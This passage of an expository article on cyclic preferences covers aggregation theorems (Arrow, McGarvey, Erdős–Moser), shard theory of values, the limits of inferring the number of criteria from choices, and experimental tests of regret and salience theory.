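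Others have also compared a person to an electorate. Steedman and Krause (1986) named their chapter on the subject after Goethe's Faust, who complains of having two souls in his breast. Vienneau (2010), in *Faustian Agents*, reports that Krause later used the word "character" for an agent's method of choosing from its conflicting rankings. This makes the aggregation rule a trait of the agent, so two people with identical criteria could differ in whether their preferences cycle. Kavka (1991), in *Is Individual Choice Less Problematic than Collective Choice?*, discusses the common assumption that individual choice is easier than collective choice. According to Musialik and Musialik, he starts from a person with several "decision-making centres".

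The philosopher Susan Hurley objected that the first condition makes no sense for criteria. Unlike voters, who can change their minds, a moral criterion can rank any given options in only one way. Similarly, the flats' prices fix how they rank on price. One reply is that an agent meets many different sets of options and needs a rule that works for all of them. However, the Stanford Encyclopedia notes that the standard reading of Arrow's condition concerns different rankings of the same options.

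Criteria may also leave some pairs of options unranked. *Plural identities and preference formation* (Binder, 2014) studies a person whose several identities, such as parent and professional, each rank only some of the options. Under a slightly modified version of Arrow's conditions, one identity determines the person's preferences, and the person can't rank two options that this identity leaves unranked. Binder's results also include cycles with only two identities, when there are more than three options. Suppose one identity ranks only A over B and C over D, while the other ranks only B over C and D over A. Someone who follows whichever identity ranks the pair will choose A over B, B over C, C over D and D over A.

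An agent can avoid the impossibility result in Arrow's theorem if it knows more than how each criterion ranks the options. The economist Amartya Sen showed that knowing how strong each voter's preferences are isn't enough, because the strengths must also be comparable between voters. For one agent, this means having an exchange rate between criteria, such as how much extra rent a better location is worth. Fixed exchange rates are the weights in a weighted sum. The sum ranks the options consistently, agrees with the criteria when they are unanimous, and compares A with B independently of C, without requiring any criterion to be a dictator.

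If all the criteria use a common scale of grades, the agent can avoid cycles with less information by comparing the options' median grades, since each option still has one value. The flats all have a median of 2, so they would tie.

It is less clear whether people have stable exchange rates between their values. Walasek and Brown (2023) ask what common criterion could make different goods comparable, and assume that no common measure of the goods' uses could explain their prices. If people work out a new exchange rate for each comparison, their weights depend on the pair, and cycles become possible again.

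### Drives that bid on actions

Shard theory is a proposal about how people and trained AI systems come to have values. Quintin Pope and Alex Turner suggested that human values are "contextually activated influences on decision-making", which they called shards. CHAI, the research centre where Turner was a postdoc, published a summary in 2022. *The Shard Theory of Human Values* gives the example of someone who feels rewarded when a friend smiles. The reward strengthens the thoughts that led to it, such as the decision to spend time with the friend, and these grow into a lasting influence on choices in similar situations. Proponents describe shards as bidding for and against plans. For example, a child's juice shard bids for plans that lead to juice.

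Having several drives, as the theory proposes, doesn't necessarily make an agent cycle. If each shard makes a bid of fixed strength for each plan and the bids add up, every plan gets one total and the weighted-sum proof applies. The strengths can change with the situation, as long as they stay the same while the agent compares the plans. A hungry agent might rank the same plans differently from a well-fed one, but neither would cycle.

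Cycles become possible when the weights depend on which pair of options is on offer. For example, someone with a health drive and a drinking drive is choosing between an evening at home, in a restaurant or in a bar. The health drive's bids are 6 for home, 4 for the restaurant and 2 for the bar. The drinking drive's bids at full strength are 0, 4 and 5, but it reaches full strength only when the bar is one of the options. Otherwise its bids count for a quarter as much.

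| Pair on offer | Total bids | Choice |
|---|---|---|
| Home or restaurant | 6 to 5 | Home |
| Restaurant or bar | 8 to 7 | Restaurant |
| Bar or home | 7 to 6 | Bar |

The person's preferences form a cycle even though both drives rank the options consistently and their bids are summed in every row. If the drinking drive stayed at full strength, the person would rank the restaurant first, the bar second and home last. If it stayed at a quarter of full strength, the order would be home, restaurant, bar.

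In *Shard Theory*, Udell (2022) treats each shard as a term in a utility function. If the shards negotiated perfectly, the agent would behave much as if maximising one blended utility function, and its choices would be transitive. Udell expects less skilful negotiation to produce inconsistent behaviour, such as alternating between binge drinking and avoiding the bar. This alternation need not involve a cycle, since the person may have one consistent ranking when a drink is in sight and another when it isn't.

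On this account, the agents whose shards work together best would be the hardest to detect by looking for cycles. It is also hard to predict how often other agents should cycle. *A framework and open questions for game theoretic shard modeling* argues that the theory's concepts can't be quantified, which makes any particular shard explanation hard to prove wrong. Until someone specifies how the strength of a shard's bid depends on the options, shard theory is compatible with both frequent cycles and none.

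## Whether the number of criteria can be read off the cycles

Shard theory leaves its aggregation rule open, but majority rule is fully specified. Even if an experimenter knew that an agent decides by majority rule and had recorded its choice from every pair in a set of options, the choices would at best give a minimum number of criteria. That minimum is low in small experiments, and it changes if the agent follows some other rule.

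### McGarvey's theorem

McGarvey (1953), in *A Theorem on the Construction of Voting Paradoxes*, proved that majority voting over consistent rankings can produce "any preference pattern whatsoever". For forced choices, a pattern is a list of one winner for each pair of options, however many cycles result.

The construction uses two rankings for each pair. If x is supposed to beat y, the first ranking starts with x, then y, followed by the other options. The second lists those other options in reverse and ends with x, then y. Both rankings put x above y but have every other pair in opposite orders, so together they add two votes to x's margin over y and leave the other margins unchanged. For the cycle A over B, B over C and C over A, the construction gives six rankings.

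| Pair to settle | First ranking | Second ranking |
|---|---|---|
| A over B | A, B, C | C, A, B |
| B over C | B, C, A | A, B, C |
| C over A | C, A, B | B, C, A |

Only three different rankings appear, each twice, and they are the rankings of Condorcet's three voters. Every choice in the cycle wins by four votes to two.

Because the construction works for every pattern, "several criteria combined by majority rule" rules out no set of pairwise choices. If an agent flips a coin for every pair and never sees the same pair twice, some set of criteria will fit its answers perfectly. The explanation yields predictions only if someone limits the number of criteria or specifies them beforehand. In *Rationalising Choice with Multi-self Models*, Ambrus and Rozen (2015) similarly conclude that even a researcher who knows exactly how the preferences of an agent's several selves combine will typically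 have nothing to test without a limit on the number of selves.

The choices don't set a maximum on the number of criteria either. Under majority rule, two criteria that rank the options in exactly opposite orders cancel out whenever two options are compared, so any number of such pairs can be added without changing the choices. A buyer who likes low prices but also enjoys the prestige of a high price could have one such pair.

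### The minimum for a given pattern

McGarvey's construction needs n(n − 1) rankings for n options, or 2,450 for 50 options. This is far more than necessary. In 1959 Stearns reduced the number to n + 2, or n + 1 when n is odd. Erdős and Moser, in *On the Representation of Directed Graphs as Unions of Orderings*, then made each couple of rankings do more work. For example, the rankings

A, B, C, D and B, A, D, C

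agree that A and B are each better than C and D, and cancel on the other two pairs, so they settle four pairs at once. By breaking a pattern into large blocks of this sort, Erdős and Moser showed that a constant multiple of n/log n rankings is always enough.

Stearns had already used a counting argument to show that the number can't grow more slowly than that. There are n! ways to rank n options, so m criteria can rank them in at most (n!)ᵐ ways. Forced choices between every pair of options can form 2^(n(n − 1)/2) patterns. If m criteria can produce every pattern, (n!)ᵐ must be at least 2^(n(n − 1)/2). For 50 options, m must be at least 5.7, so at least six criteria are needed.

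Some patterns on 50 options need at least seven criteria, because the minimum for forced choices is always odd. *k-Majority Digraphs and the Hardness of Voting* (Bachmeier, Brandt and colleagues, 2017) shows that with an even number of criteria and no ties, the winner of each pair leads by at least two votes, so removing any one criterion changes no winner.

By the same count, five criteria can produce fewer than one in 10⁴⁶ of the possible patterns on 50 options, so a limit of five is a serious prediction at that size. If five criteria reproduced all 1,225 of an agent's pairwise choices, those choices would almost certainly not be coin flips, but they could still come from fewer criteria or from another rule.

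### What three criteria can and cannot produce

The limit excludes nothing in small experiments, because three criteria can produce every pattern on up to seven options. Seven options allow about two million patterns. Erdős and Moser describe one in which every option beats exactly three others and no four options form a consistent ranking. It contains 14 cycles of three, the most that seven options allow, yet it needs no more criteria than a single cycle does. The number of cycles is therefore a poor guide to the number of criteria. May used three marriage candidates and Tversky five gambles, so three criteria and majority rule would have fitted any choices a subject made between pairs.

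Three criteria can produce every preference pattern on up to seven options, but not every pattern on eight. *Tournaments not inducible by five voters* (Chindelevitch and Harutyunyan, 2026) reports that three criteria cannot produce 96 of the 6,880 patterns on eight options, counting patterns that differ only in their labels as one. The paper also narrows down the number of options at which five criteria are no longer enough.

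| Number of options | Criteria needed for the most demanding pattern |
|---|---|
| 3 to 7 | 3 |
| 8 to 12 | 5 |
| 13 to 21 | At least 5 (whether 5 are always enough is unknown) |
| 22 or more | At least 7 |

The entry for 12 options is based on a check of all of the roughly 900 million patterns on 11 options, with every way of adding a twelfth. The smallest explicit pattern known to need more than five criteria used to have over 600 million options. Later discoveries reduced this to 43, then 23, and finally 22, and several patterns of that last size are known.

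In the example of the flats, location opposes the choice of B over A, size opposes C over B, and price opposes A over C. As in the cycle of twelve options, every criterion has to oppose at least one choice, and two of the three can't oppose the same one, because that choice would then lose the vote. This leads to an exact condition, stated in *Recognizing k-inducible Digraphs is NP-complete* (Brandt and Frank, 2026). Three criteria can produce a pattern if and only if we can give each choice one of three colours so that every cycle contains all three. With seven options or fewer, such a colouring always exists. With eight, the cycles can overlap so that every colouring leaves some cycle without one of the colours, and three criteria then can't produce the pattern.

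Finding such a colouring can be very hard. Brandt and Frank proved that deciding whether three criteria are enough is NP-complete, and that the same is true for any larger fixed number if ties are allowed. A proposed set of rankings is therefore easy to check, but unless P = NP, which most computer scientists doubt, no method can quickly decide for every large pattern whether such a set exists.

One quick test of whether three criteria could produce a pattern of choices is to calculate the largest share of criteria that could support each choice, with any number of criteria allowed. With three criteria, every choice has the support of at least two, so the share must be at least two-thirds. All 96 exceptions on eight options fail this test, with a share of only 65 percent. However, in *Tournaments determined by three and five voters*, Chindelevitch and Harutyunyan (2026) found 1,013 patterns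 on ten options that pass the test but that three criteria still can't produce.

Errors in an agent's choices are a bigger obstacle than computing time. Bachmeier and colleagues tried for six weeks to find out whether five criteria could produce a certain pattern of choices among 23 options, but their program didn't finish. With a more specialised search, Chindelevitch and Harutyunyan showed in 22 hours on a laptop that five criteria can't produce it. But if any one of the pattern's 253 choices is reversed, five are enough, so an agent with this pattern that made one mistake would appear to need five criteria instead of seven or more. Mistakes can also raise the minimum. An agent with a single criterion still looks consistent if it reverses one choice between neighbouring options in its ranking, but reversing a choice between options further apart creates a cycle and raises the minimum from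 one to three.

### The number depends on the rule

All these minimums assume that every criterion counts in every choice. *Rationalizing Choice Functions by Multiple Rationales* (Kalai, Rubinstein and Spiegler, 2002) drops that assumption and lets a different ranking govern each choice. The option the agent picks only has to rank first among those available in at least one of the agent's rankings. Two rankings are then enough to explain the choices between flats. The price ranking (C, B, A) accounts for choosing B over A and C over B, and the location ranking (A, C, B) accounts for choosing A over C. The size ranking, which majority rule required, is no longer needed.

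If the agent only ever chooses from pairs, two rankings are enough to account for its choices among any number of options, because each choice agrees with either a given ranking or its reverse. The number of rankings needed therefore shows only whether the choices are consistent.

Choices from larger sets are more demanding. Kalai and colleagues prove that N − 1 rankings are always enough for N options, and that the share of possible choice patterns that need fewer shrinks towards zero as N grows. They regard the explanation as less meaningful the more rankings it needs. That is a sensible way to judge an explanation, but their own examples show that the smallest number of rankings can be far from the number of considerations the agent has:

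- A diner who always orders the second-cheapest wine, whatever is on the list, can work from a single ranking by price. For choices from every possible selection of 16 wines, the smallest number of rankings is four.
- A voter orders the candidates from left to right and always picks the one in the middle. With 100 candidates, the smallest number lies between 41 and 91. Kalai and colleagues suggest that two opposed rankings, which the voter tries to balance, may be a better explanation.
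- An agent takes the option with the highest value on one criterion if that value is above some threshold, and otherwise takes the best option on a second criterion. It uses two criteria, but one ranking reproduces all its choices.

A third rule, which resembles the case of the person with several identities in the previous section, allows rankings to leave pairs unranked. The agent prefers x to y whenever at least one of these incomplete rankings places x above y. *Directed Graphs as Unions of Partial Orders* (Fishburn and Spencer, 1971) shows that the number of rankings needed for the most demanding pattern on n options grows only like log₂ n under this rule, and log₂ n is about 10 for a thousand options. For majority rule, the counting argument gives a minimum of 59 rankings for the same number of options.

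So the same three choices can give quite different counts.

| How the agent decides | Fewest components that produce one cycle of three |
|---|---|
| Majority rule over criteria | Three rankings |
| Incomplete rankings, any of which can settle a pair | Three rankings, each covering one pair |
| Lexicographic semiorder | Two criteria and a threshold |
| A different ranking may govern each choice | Two rankings |
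| Direct comparison of the two options | One function v(x, y) |

The last row holds for every pattern, since v(x, y) can be +1 whenever the agent chooses x over y and −1 whenever it chooses y. Like majority rule with unlimited criteria, a comparative evaluator makes no predictions until someone restricts the form of v. An experimenter who infers from a cycle that an agent has three criteria has therefore already assumed majority rule, or something like it.

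### Choice rates do not settle the number

Asking each question many times gives the experimenter a rate for each pair instead of a single answer, but the rates still don't show how many rankings the agent has.

An agent with shifting rankings, also known as a mixture of rankings, might rank three options A, B, C half the time and C, B, A the other half. It would then pick each option in each pair 50 percent of the time. The rates would be the same if it used all six possible rankings equally often, or if it had no rankings and flipped a coin.

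Offering all three options at once would separate the first two cases, since an agent that only uses A, B, C and C, B, A never picks B. With four options even that fails. Compare an agent that alternates at random between the rankings

A, B, C, D and B, A, D, C

with one that alternates between

A, B, D, C and B, A, C, D.

The two agents choose each option at the same rate, whatever set we offer them. A third agent that draws from all four rankings with equal probability has the same rates, so even the rates for every possible set can't distinguish two rankings from four. *On the (Non-)Uniqueness of Random Non-Expected Utility* (2026) credits Fishburn with showing in 1998 that choice rates don't generally identify the mixture behind them. A count of fitted rankings, like the number of hidden orderings that Chawla and colleagues estimate for language models, therefore depends on the fitted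 model's assumptions as well as on the choices.

Some assumptions make the mixture unique. For choices between gambles, Gul and Pesendorfer showed in 2006 that it is enough to assume every ranking obeys expected utility theory, which values a gamble by the average utility of its outcomes. This is a strong assumption, and if it is false, the unique mixture it gives may be wrong. Turansick worked out in 2022 exactly which choice rates are compatible with only one mixture.

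Recording which answers occur together can help more. *Random Non-Expected Utility* (2020) points out that joint choices from several sets can improve identification. In the example with four options, the first agent prefers A to B exactly when it prefers C to D, and the second prefers A to B exactly when it prefers D to C. An experimenter who asks both questions while the agent is using the same ranking can tell the agents apart immediately. But if the agent draws a new ranking for every question, the two answers are independent, and recording them together adds no information.

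Choice rates also don't constrain majority rule when the agent perceives its criteria with noise. Makhijani and Ugander (2018), in *Social Choice Random Utility Models of Intransitive Pairwise Comparisons*, apply majority rule to three attributes and add random noise to each comparison. They show that this model can reproduce any choice rates among three options, so an experiment with three options can't refute it, even with unlimited repetitions.

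With more options the model can fail, but it becomes difficult to fit. Researchers usually estimate such models by maximising the likelihood of the observed choices, which is easiest when the log-likelihood is concave and so has no separate peaks. Makhijani and Ugander prove that models that allow cycles can't guarantee a concave log-likelihood. In these models, each option has a position in a space of attributes, and a function turns two positions into a choice rate. In a cycle, that function is above one-half for the pairs (A, B), (B, C) and (C, A). Averaging the three pairs gives a pair of identical positions, where the rate must be exactly one-half. If the logarithm of the function were concave, the rate there would be above one-half, so it can't be concave. A fitting program can therefore stop at a lower peak, and two runs on the same choices may produce different sets of criteria.

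### The ranking part and the cyclic part

Researchers can instead measure how strongly a set of comparisons tends towards a cycle, without saying anything about what produced it. Zwicker (1991), in *The voters' paradox, spin, and the Borda count*, borrows a method that electrical engineers use to analyse the flow of current in a circuit. Write m(x, y) for the margin by which x beats y, meaning the number of criteria that favour x minus the number that favour y. For three options, the cyclic part is the average margin around the loop:

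[m(A, B) + m(B, C) + m(C, A)] / 3.

Subtracting the average of the three margins around the cycle from each margin leaves amounts that add up to zero. These amounts make up the ranking part, and they always equal the differences between three scores, one for each option and proportional to its Borda count. Statisticians use a general version of this split, called HodgeRank, for larger sets of options.

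In Condorcet's example with 60 voters, the margins were 6 for A over B, 24 for B over C and 10 for C over A. The cyclic part is their average, 40/3, or about 13.3. Subtracting it from each margin leaves −7.3, 10.7 and −3.3, which alone would rank B first, A second and C last. The majorities form a cycle because the cyclic part is large enough to make all three margins positive. If the ranking part had been large enough, the majorities would have been consistent and the cyclic part would have been hidden.

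Zwicker's analysis shows that even a single consistent ranking has a cyclic part. This is a good reason not to infer more inner conflict, or more criteria, from a larger cyclic part. For example, the ranking A, B, C has margins of 1, 1 and −1 around the loop, which average 1/3. The next table divides each margin by the number of criteria to make the sets comparable.

| Criteria | Margins: A over B, B over C, C over A | Cyclic part | Ranking part |
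|---|---|---|---|
| A, B, C alone | 1, 1, −1 | 1/3 | 2/3, 2/3, −4/3 |
| A, B, C and its reverse | 0, 0, 0 | 0 | 0, 0, 0 |
| Condorcet's three rankings | 1/3, 1/3, 1/3 | 1/3 | 0, 0, 0 |
| All six rankings | 0, 0, 0 | 0 | 0, 0, 0 |

One criterion has the same cyclic part as Condorcet's three criteria. They differ only in the ranking part, which cancels out among Condorcet's rankings, leaving only the cycle. Even two criteria that disagree about everything together have no cyclic part. Making a hundred copies of Condorcet's three rankings would not change the table.

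When the margins come from one agent's choice rates, the result also depends on the scale used to measure them. Suppose an agent gives A, B and C fixed scores of 2, 1 and 0 and chooses with noise, following the same logistic formula as before. It picks A over B and B over C 73 percent of the time, and A over C 88 percent of the time. If we define each margin as the difference between the two options' rates, the margins around the loop are 0.46, 0.46 and −0.76, and the cyclic part is about 0.05, even though the agent has one consistent ranking. If we measure the margins in log-odds instead, they are 1, 1 and −2, and the cyclic part is zero.

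## One evaluator that compares options: regret, salience and skew-symmetric utility

A comparative evaluator makes no predictions unless its function v(x, y) is restricted, so economists have proposed specific forms for v. Some of these forms predict the direction of a cycle, and for certain options they predict the opposite direction from majority rule.

### Scoring pairs of options

Skew symmetry, v(x, y) = −v(y, x), requires only that the evaluator give the same verdict whichever option comes first. *Identifying Nontransitive Preferences* (Alós-Ferrer, Fehr and Garagnani, 2024) treats the size of v as the strength of the preference. If v(x, y) is always the difference between two fixed scores, u(x) − u(y), the agent's preferences can't cycle. For the gambler with the specially numbered dice, v(x, y) is instead the chance that x wins minus the chance that y wins, which allows a cycle.

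In the 1980s the decision theorist Peter Fishburn developed a version for lotteries:

v(p, q) = Σᵢ Σⱼ pᵢ qⱼ v(xᵢ, xⱼ).

Here pᵢ and qⱼ are the probabilities that lotteries p and q give the outcomes xᵢ and xⱼ. The formula averages v(xᵢ, xⱼ) over all possible pairs of outcomes, with one outcome drawn independently from each lottery. This average is linear in each lottery separately, so the theory is called skew-symmetric bilinear utility. If v(xᵢ, xⱼ) is u(xᵢ) − u(xⱼ), the average is the difference between the two expected utilities, and the theory reduces to expected utility theory.

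Fishburn's theory drops transitivity but still guarantees a best choice, as long as the agent can mix its options. Take the three investment portfolios that formed a cycle, and let v be the chance that one portfolio does better than another minus the chance that it does worse. Then A beats B by 1/3, B beats C by 1/3 and C beats A by 1/9, so every portfolio loses to another. But a lottery that gives A with probability 3/7, B with 1/7 and C with 3/7 ties with all three. Against A, the chance of getting B lowers the lottery's score by 1/7 × 1/3 and the chance of getting C raises it by 3/7 × 1/9. Both amounts equal 1/21, so they cancel. Because the formula is linear, a lottery that ties with each portfolio also ties with every mixture of them, so nothing beats it.

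The same mathematics explains why someone who plays rock, paper and scissors each a third of the time can't lose on average. Von Neumann's minimax theorem guarantees such a mixture for any finite set of options. *Continuous SSB representation of preferences* (Pištěk, 2018) proves that a best lottery can also exist when there are infinitely many outcomes. *Decision Analysis under States-Additive SSB Preferences* (1987) shows how to find the best choice by linear programming, a standard optimisation method.

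However, the mixture is best only until the draw. Someone whose lottery has just produced portfolio A would still prefer C. An experimenter who forces a choice from every pair doesn't offer mixtures, and would see the cycle.

### Regret theory

Loomes and Sugden (1982), in *Regret theory*, proposed a form of v for people who expect to find out what the rejected option would have paid. Such a person anticipates regret if the other option does better, and satisfaction if it does worse. The theory compares gambles state by state, a state being one way in which the uncertainty could turn out. In the form that Loomes, Starmer and Sugden (1991), in *Observing Violations of Transitivity by Experimental Methods*, tested, the person prefers x to y when

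p₁Ψ(x₁, y₁) + p₂Ψ(x₂, y₂) + … > 0,

where pᵢ is the probability of state i, and xᵢ and yᵢ are what the two gambles pay in that state. The function Ψ is skew-symmetric and increases with the first payoff. The distinctive assumption is regret aversion, which means that for any amounts x > y > z,

Ψ(x, z) > Ψ(x, y) + Ψ(y, z).

A common version sets Ψ(x, y) = Q(u(x) − u(y)), where u is the utility of money and Q gives disproportionate weight to large differences. One large gap therefore counts for more than the two smaller gaps that make it up combined.

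Lottery tickets can show how this produces a cycle. Each of the three flats becomes a ticket, its scores become prizes in pounds, and three equally likely ball colours replace price, size and location.

| Ticket | Red | Green | Blue |
|---|---|---|---|
| A | £1 | £2 | £3 |
| B | £2 | £3 | £1 |
| C | £3 | £1 | £2 |

Ticket A pays £2 more than B on blue and £1 less on red and on green. If Q squares the differences, A's advantage is 4 − 1 − 1 = 2, so the person chooses A. By the same sum, B beats C and C beats A. The exact curve doesn't matter, because every one of these comparisons comes to

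Ψ(3, 1) − Ψ(3, 2) − Ψ(2, 1),

which regret aversion makes positive by definition. Anyone with even slight regret aversion therefore chooses A over B, B over C and C over A. Majority rule over the colours gives 1 − 1 − 1 = −1 in each comparison, and so the reverse cycle.

All three tickets offer an equal chance of £1, £2 or £3, so Fishburn's formula for independent lotteries would score every pair at zero. The regret cycle comes entirely from which prizes the tickets pay in the same state.

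Regret theory needs an extension to cover choices from more than two options. Loomes and Sugden provide one in *Some implications of a more general form of regret theory*. They show that, under the extended theory, a person with cyclic preferences neither cycles through the options forever nor is bankrupted by a money pump.

### Salience theory

Salience theory, which Bordalo, Gennaioli and Shleifer proposed in 2012, predicts the same cycle but explains it by attention instead of emotion. Someone comparing two gambles attends most to the states in which their payoffs contrast most sharply. The person ranks the states by contrast, gives the top state its full weight, multiplies the weight of the next by δ and that of the third by δ², and so on. A δ of 1 means equal attention to every state, and a smaller δ means more attention to the sharpest contrasts.

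Between tickets A and B, the sharpest contrast is on blue, where £3 faces £1. If the person values money in proportion to its amount, A's advantage is proportional to

2 − δ − δ² = (1 − δ)(2 + δ),

which is positive for every δ below 1. The other two pairs give the same expression, so the person again chooses A over B, B over C and C over A.

Both theories give the large gap extra weight, but in different ways. In regret theory, a state's contribution depends only on its probability and its two payoffs, while in salience theory it also depends on how sharp the contrasts are in the other states. Alós-Ferrer and colleagues still place both theories in the same family, because each can be written as a particular v(x, y) for pairs of gambles.

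### What the direction of a cycle rules out

Birnbaum (2020), in *Reanalysis of Butler and Pogrebna (2018) using true and error model*, uses one formula for cycles in both directions. It raises each difference in utility to a power β. A β above 1 gives regret cycles and a β below 1 can give majority-rule cycles, as with the power functions applied to the flats earlier.

A cycle in the regret direction is therefore evidence against majority rule. It is also evidence against an agent that draws one criterion at random for each choice, which would produce the regret cycle for the three flats with probability only 1/27. But an agent with several criteria will also cycle in that direction if it exaggerates large differences between flats, so a regret cycle isn't evidence against several criteria in general.

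Loomes, Starmer and Sugden built an experiment around direction. Earlier researchers had found that people often put a higher price on a gamble with a small chance of a large prize, yet choose a safer gamble over it. A preference cycle could explain this reversal, but so could the difference between pricing and choosing. Loomes and colleagues therefore asked only for choices. One of their ten sets of gambles was this:

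| Gamble | 30% chance | 30% chance | 40% chance |
|---|---|---|---|
| A | £18 | £0 | £0 |
| B | £8 | £8 | £0 |
| C | £4 | £4 | £4 |

Regret theory allows every consistent ranking of these gambles, as well as the cycle B over A, C over B and A over C. It excludes the opposite cycle because A's £14 lead over C in the first column counts for more than its £10 lead over B and B's £4 lead over C combined, and no other column favours the opposite cycle. A person with the permitted cycle would value A at more than £4 and B at less than £4 but still choose B over A, which is the reversal researchers had observed.

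Each of the 200 participants faced five such triples and could go back and revise earlier answers. At the end, a die roll picked one choice to play for real money. In each of the ten triples, between 14 and 29 percent of responses were cycles, and more of them ran in the regret direction than in the opposite one. Ninety-eight participants cycled only in the regret direction, 19 only in the opposite direction, and 11 in both, while 72 never cycled.

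In two of the triples, regret theory and majority rule over the states predict opposite cycles. In one, A paid £10 with probability 40 percent and £3 otherwise, B paid £7.50 with probability 70 percent and £1 otherwise, and C paid £5 for certain. The payoffs were lined up so that A did better than B with probability 70 percent, B did better than C with probability 70 percent, and C did better than A with probability 60 percent. Majority rule therefore predicts A over B, B over C and C over A. Of 100 participants, one made that cycle and 28 made the reverse. In the other triple, the counts were 1 and 20.

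Random errors can produce more cycles in one direction than the other, although Loomes and colleagues reasoned that they would produce equal numbers. Someone who ranks C over B over A needs one error to produce the regret cycle and two to produce the opposite one, and in all ten triples the most common ranking was one error away from the regret cycle. But if a person with a consistent ranking errs equally often on all three pairs, and in no more than half of the choices, the chance of any particular cycle is at most 4/27, or about 15 percent. Errors could explain the 28 percent only if they were concentrated on one pair.

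Repeated choices give stronger evidence. Butler and Pogrebna designed 11 triples to produce majority-rule cycles and had 100 people make every choice twice. In one triple, X paid £15, £15 or £3 with equal probability, Y always paid £10, and Z paid £27, £5 or £5 with equal probability. Majority rule predicts X over Y, Y over Z and Z over X. Birnbaum found that nobody made this cycle both times, but 26 people repeated the reverse cycle. After allowing for errors, Birnbaum found convincing evidence of the reverse cycle in three of the 11 triples, where an estimated 34 to 51 percent of participants preferred the options in that order. In the triple most favourable to majority rule, only seven people repeated the predicted cycle.

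Participants had to rank the three gambles between the two rounds. In the triple with X, Y and Z, the number who made the reverse cycle fell from 59 to 39. The ranking may have led some people to drop it.

### Whether the layout causes the cycles

The tables in which experimenters present gambles could produce these cycles without regret. Starmer and Sugden (1993) found that people give an outcome more weight when it is split across two columns than when it fills one column with the same total probability. This "event-splitting" largely accounted for an earlier effect that researchers had attributed to regret. In the £18, £8 and £4 triple, B's £8 fills two columns when B is compared with A, but one when B is compared with C. B therefore looks better against A than against C, which favours choosing B over A and C over B, as in the regret cycle.

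Starmer and Sugden (1998), in *Testing Alternative Explanations of Cyclical Choices*, tested this and other explanations in four experiments. They found the same cycles and concluded that event-splitting was not the cause. Humphrey (1998), in *Non-transitive Choice*, gives their rates for the £18 triple. With the original tables, 12.2 percent of participants cycled in the regret direction and 2.2 percent in the other. When every outcome filled the same number of columns throughout, the rates were 11.1 and 3.3 percent.

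Humphrey pointed out that a different group had seen each layout, and that the groups seemed to differ in how cautious they were. Humphrey therefore ran a new experiment in which all 80 participants saw every layout. Regret cycles were more common than the opposite cycles in all nine triples (7.5 to 17.5 percent versus 0 to 2.5 percent). Removing the split lowered the rate of regret cycles from 17.5 to 7.5 percent for one set of gambles but raised it from 13.8 to 16.3 percent for another, so event-splitting can't be the whole explanation.

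*Testing Alternative Explanations of Cyclical Choices* found that cycles were more frequent, and more often in the regret direction, when a table lined up the payoffs by state than when each gamble was described separately. We would expect this if the cycles come from comparing payoffs within a state, since the table makes that easier. But it also means that the experimenter can change v by changing how the payoffs are laid out.

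### A test fitted to each person

Experimenters who give everyone the same gambles may miss the ones that would make a particular person's preferences cycle. Baillon, Bleichrodt and Cillo (2015), in *A Tailor-Made Test of Intransitive Choice*, first measured each person's regret function and then built gambles to fit it.

Baillon and colleagues asked 54 students what prize would make a 1/3 chance of winning it, with €11 otherwise, as good as a 1/3 chance of €20, with €16 otherwise. They then replaced the €20 with the student's answer and asked again. According to regret theory, utility rises by the same amount from each answer to the next. Starting from €20, the average answers were €33, €45.50, €60.90, €75.60 and €90.40. They used further questions to measure how strongly each student exaggerated large differences. After they dropped four students with erratic answers, 35 of the remaining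 50 showed the curve that regret aversion requires.

They then used each student's steps to build 14 triples of gambles. One triple has the same pattern of leads as the lottery tickets, but different prizes. The three states are equally likely, and €20 is step 0.

| Gamble | State 1 | State 2 | State 3 |
|---|---|---|---|
| A | Step 4 | Step 4 | Step 2 |
| B | Step 2 | Step 5 | Step 3 |
| C | Step 3 | Step 3 | Step 4 |

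In every pair, one gamble leads by two steps in one state and trails by one step in each of the other states. Regret aversion predicts A over B, B over C and C over A, and majority rule predicts the reverse. Six percent of the students chose in the cycle that regret aversion predicts, and 4 percent chose in the reverse cycle.

Across the 14 triples, 6 to 20 percent of students cycled. On average, about 4 percent cycled in the regret direction and about 6 percent in the opposite direction. When Baillon and colleagues simulated people who follow regret theory with errors, the total share who cycled was always above 25 percent, and usually about 50 percent in the more realistic simulations.

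Noise alone could account for the observed cycles. When the students faced the same choice again, they changed their answer 27 percent of the time. If someone has a consistent ranking and errs equally often in every pair, the cycle rate is half the rate of changed answers, or 13.5 percent here. The observed cycle rate averaged about 10 percent.

These results are a particular problem for regret theory because, as Alós-Ferrer and colleagues note, it departs from expected utility theory only by allowing intransitivity. The students' earlier answers violated expected utility, so regret theory implies they should have cycled. Prospect theory, which gives each gamble one value but lets an outcome's weight depend on its rank within that gamble, predicted individual choices better, though not perfectly. Baillon and colleagues suspect that the mistake is treating each state separately. Salience theory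 doesn't do this, so their result counts less directly against it. Baillon and colleagues also acknowledge that they measured regret with two-outcome gambles but tested it with three-outcome ones, which are harder to compare.

Other tests have also gone against regret theory. In an experiment with repeated choices, Birnbaum and Schmidt (2008) found that very few people repeated an intransitive pattern. *Risky decision making* (2016) cites a later experiment that did not find the cycles that must occur under a general model that includes both regret theory and majority rule. Birnbaum's reanalysis shows that some gambles do produce repeatable cycles in the regret direction, but the regret formula has not predicted well which people will cycle or over which gambles.

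### Whether it is really one evaluator

To compare two gambles, regret theory compares their payoffs in each state and adds up the results. More money is better in every state, so the payoffs in any one state rank the gambles consistently, as a criterion does. One could therefore object that regret theory is itself a theory of several criteria, and that its cycles support the several-criteria interpretation.

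We can't tell from the formulas whether an agent has one evaluator or several, because each description can be translated into the other. The sum of several skew-symmetric functions is also skew-symmetric, so an agent that adds up its comparisons on price, size and location also has a single v. Brandl and Brandt (2017), in *Arrovian Aggregation via Pairwise Utilitarianism*, apply this to an electorate by adding up the voters' functions. *Axiomatization of a Preference for Most Probable Winner* makes a similar translation for majority rule over possible futures. Choosing the option more likely to win has a skew-symmetric bilinear form with the same structure as regret theory, but with a preference for winning in place of regret aversion.

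A state differs from a criterion like price because a pound is worth the same to the agent on red as on blue, and only the probability of each colour affects its weight. Regret theory therefore has to explain every choice with one function Ψ and the probabilities that the experimenter announces. An agent with several criteria could need a different function for each, with weights the experimenter doesn't know. If the experimenter swaps the red and blue prizes on all three tickets, the regretful person's choices should stay the same, but there is no reason to expect this when someone swaps the price and size scores of three flats.

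Another test is to rearrange which prize goes with which state while leaving each gamble's odds unchanged. Birnbaum explains that regret theory implies this can reverse a cycle. An evaluator that treats the gambles as independent would make the same choices as before. Butler and Pogrebna apparently kept the prizes in the same positions throughout, so we can't tell from their data which happens.

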